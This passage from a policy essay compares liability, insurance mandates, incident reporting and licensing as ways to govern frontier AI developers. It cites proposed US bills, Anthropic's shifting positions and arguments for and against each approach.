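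In October, Representative Lori Trahan released the draft CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). Her separate FRONTIER Act, as introduced in July, would have made the largest developers hire licensed verifiers. It did not require insurance, but Weil thought an amendment could add that requirement. In Europe, the withdrawal of the proposed AI liability directive has led to new calls for liability rules (Jahangir, 2026, *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*).

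Anthropic told California lawmakers in 2024 that it favoured holding developers responsible for actual catastrophes over enforcing rules beforehand. It proposed that a developer share liability if its safety plan fell short of best practice and this contributed materially to the catastrophe. Weil objected that best practice may not be good enough when nobody has solved the underlying safety problems, and that a developer can't be made to pay after the worst catastrophes.

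By November 2026 Anthropic was asking for rules that apply before any harm occurs. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, its chief executive, Amodei (2026), sets out five principles for legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, external evaluators inside the companies, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and a controlled pace for the whole frontier. Liability is not one of the five, though Sellers (2026), in *Anthropic slams the brakes on AI development (again). Should we be worried?*, suggests that Anthropic's position on liability may matter most to insurers.

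Other writers fear that liability will slow development too much. Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* points out that vaccines, rocket launches and social media all received protection from lawsuits, and warns that liability could halt the growth of the software industry. Weil answers that developers would slow down only when the harm they expected to pay for approached the benefits, and that they should slow down at that point. His answer works only if courts measure the harm fairly well.

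### Reporting and direct regulation

Schwarcz and Wolff would rather have regulators require standard incident reports than wait for insurers to collect the data, as happened with cyberattacks. Many advocacy groups want to go further. In a September 2026 letter to the Senate, ARI (2026), Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and others asked for binding government safety standards and mandatory independent audits. The MONITOR Act, one of the three bills Hashim and colleagues describe, would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model.

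For the worst risks, direct regulation has one clear advantage over insurance, which is that a regulator can block a dangerous model without estimating a premium or having enough money to pay for the disaster. But regulators face the same shortage of knowledge as insurers. TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026) describes a draft bill in which Anthropic proposed blocking models that threatened more than $1 billion in damage, or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. To apply such a threshold, officials would have to judge what a model might do.

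Supporters of insurance reply that it can work alongside reporting and regulation. The Institute for Law & AI argues that liability adjusts automatically to the size of the risk and lets companies choose the precautions, which they often understand best. Trout adds that insurers can try out precautions that governments later require, as happened with airbags. He concedes that successful private oversight could leave the government with less expertise. He is less worried that insurers would lobby to weaken liability law, citing a study that found surprisingly little sign of their influence on American reforms in the 1970s and 1980s.

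Nuclear power supports the case for combining licensing with an insurance mandate, since insurers there had influence largely because a regulator could close a plant. If Congress required a licence to release a frontier model, it could make insurance a condition of the licence, and the insurer could ask to see the incident reports and audits that the regulator already received. The licence and the reports would still be useful if no insurer offered enough cover. Under an insurance mandate alone, the insurer would have to gather the evidence and write the safety rules itself, and no regulator would act on losses too large for the insurer to pay.
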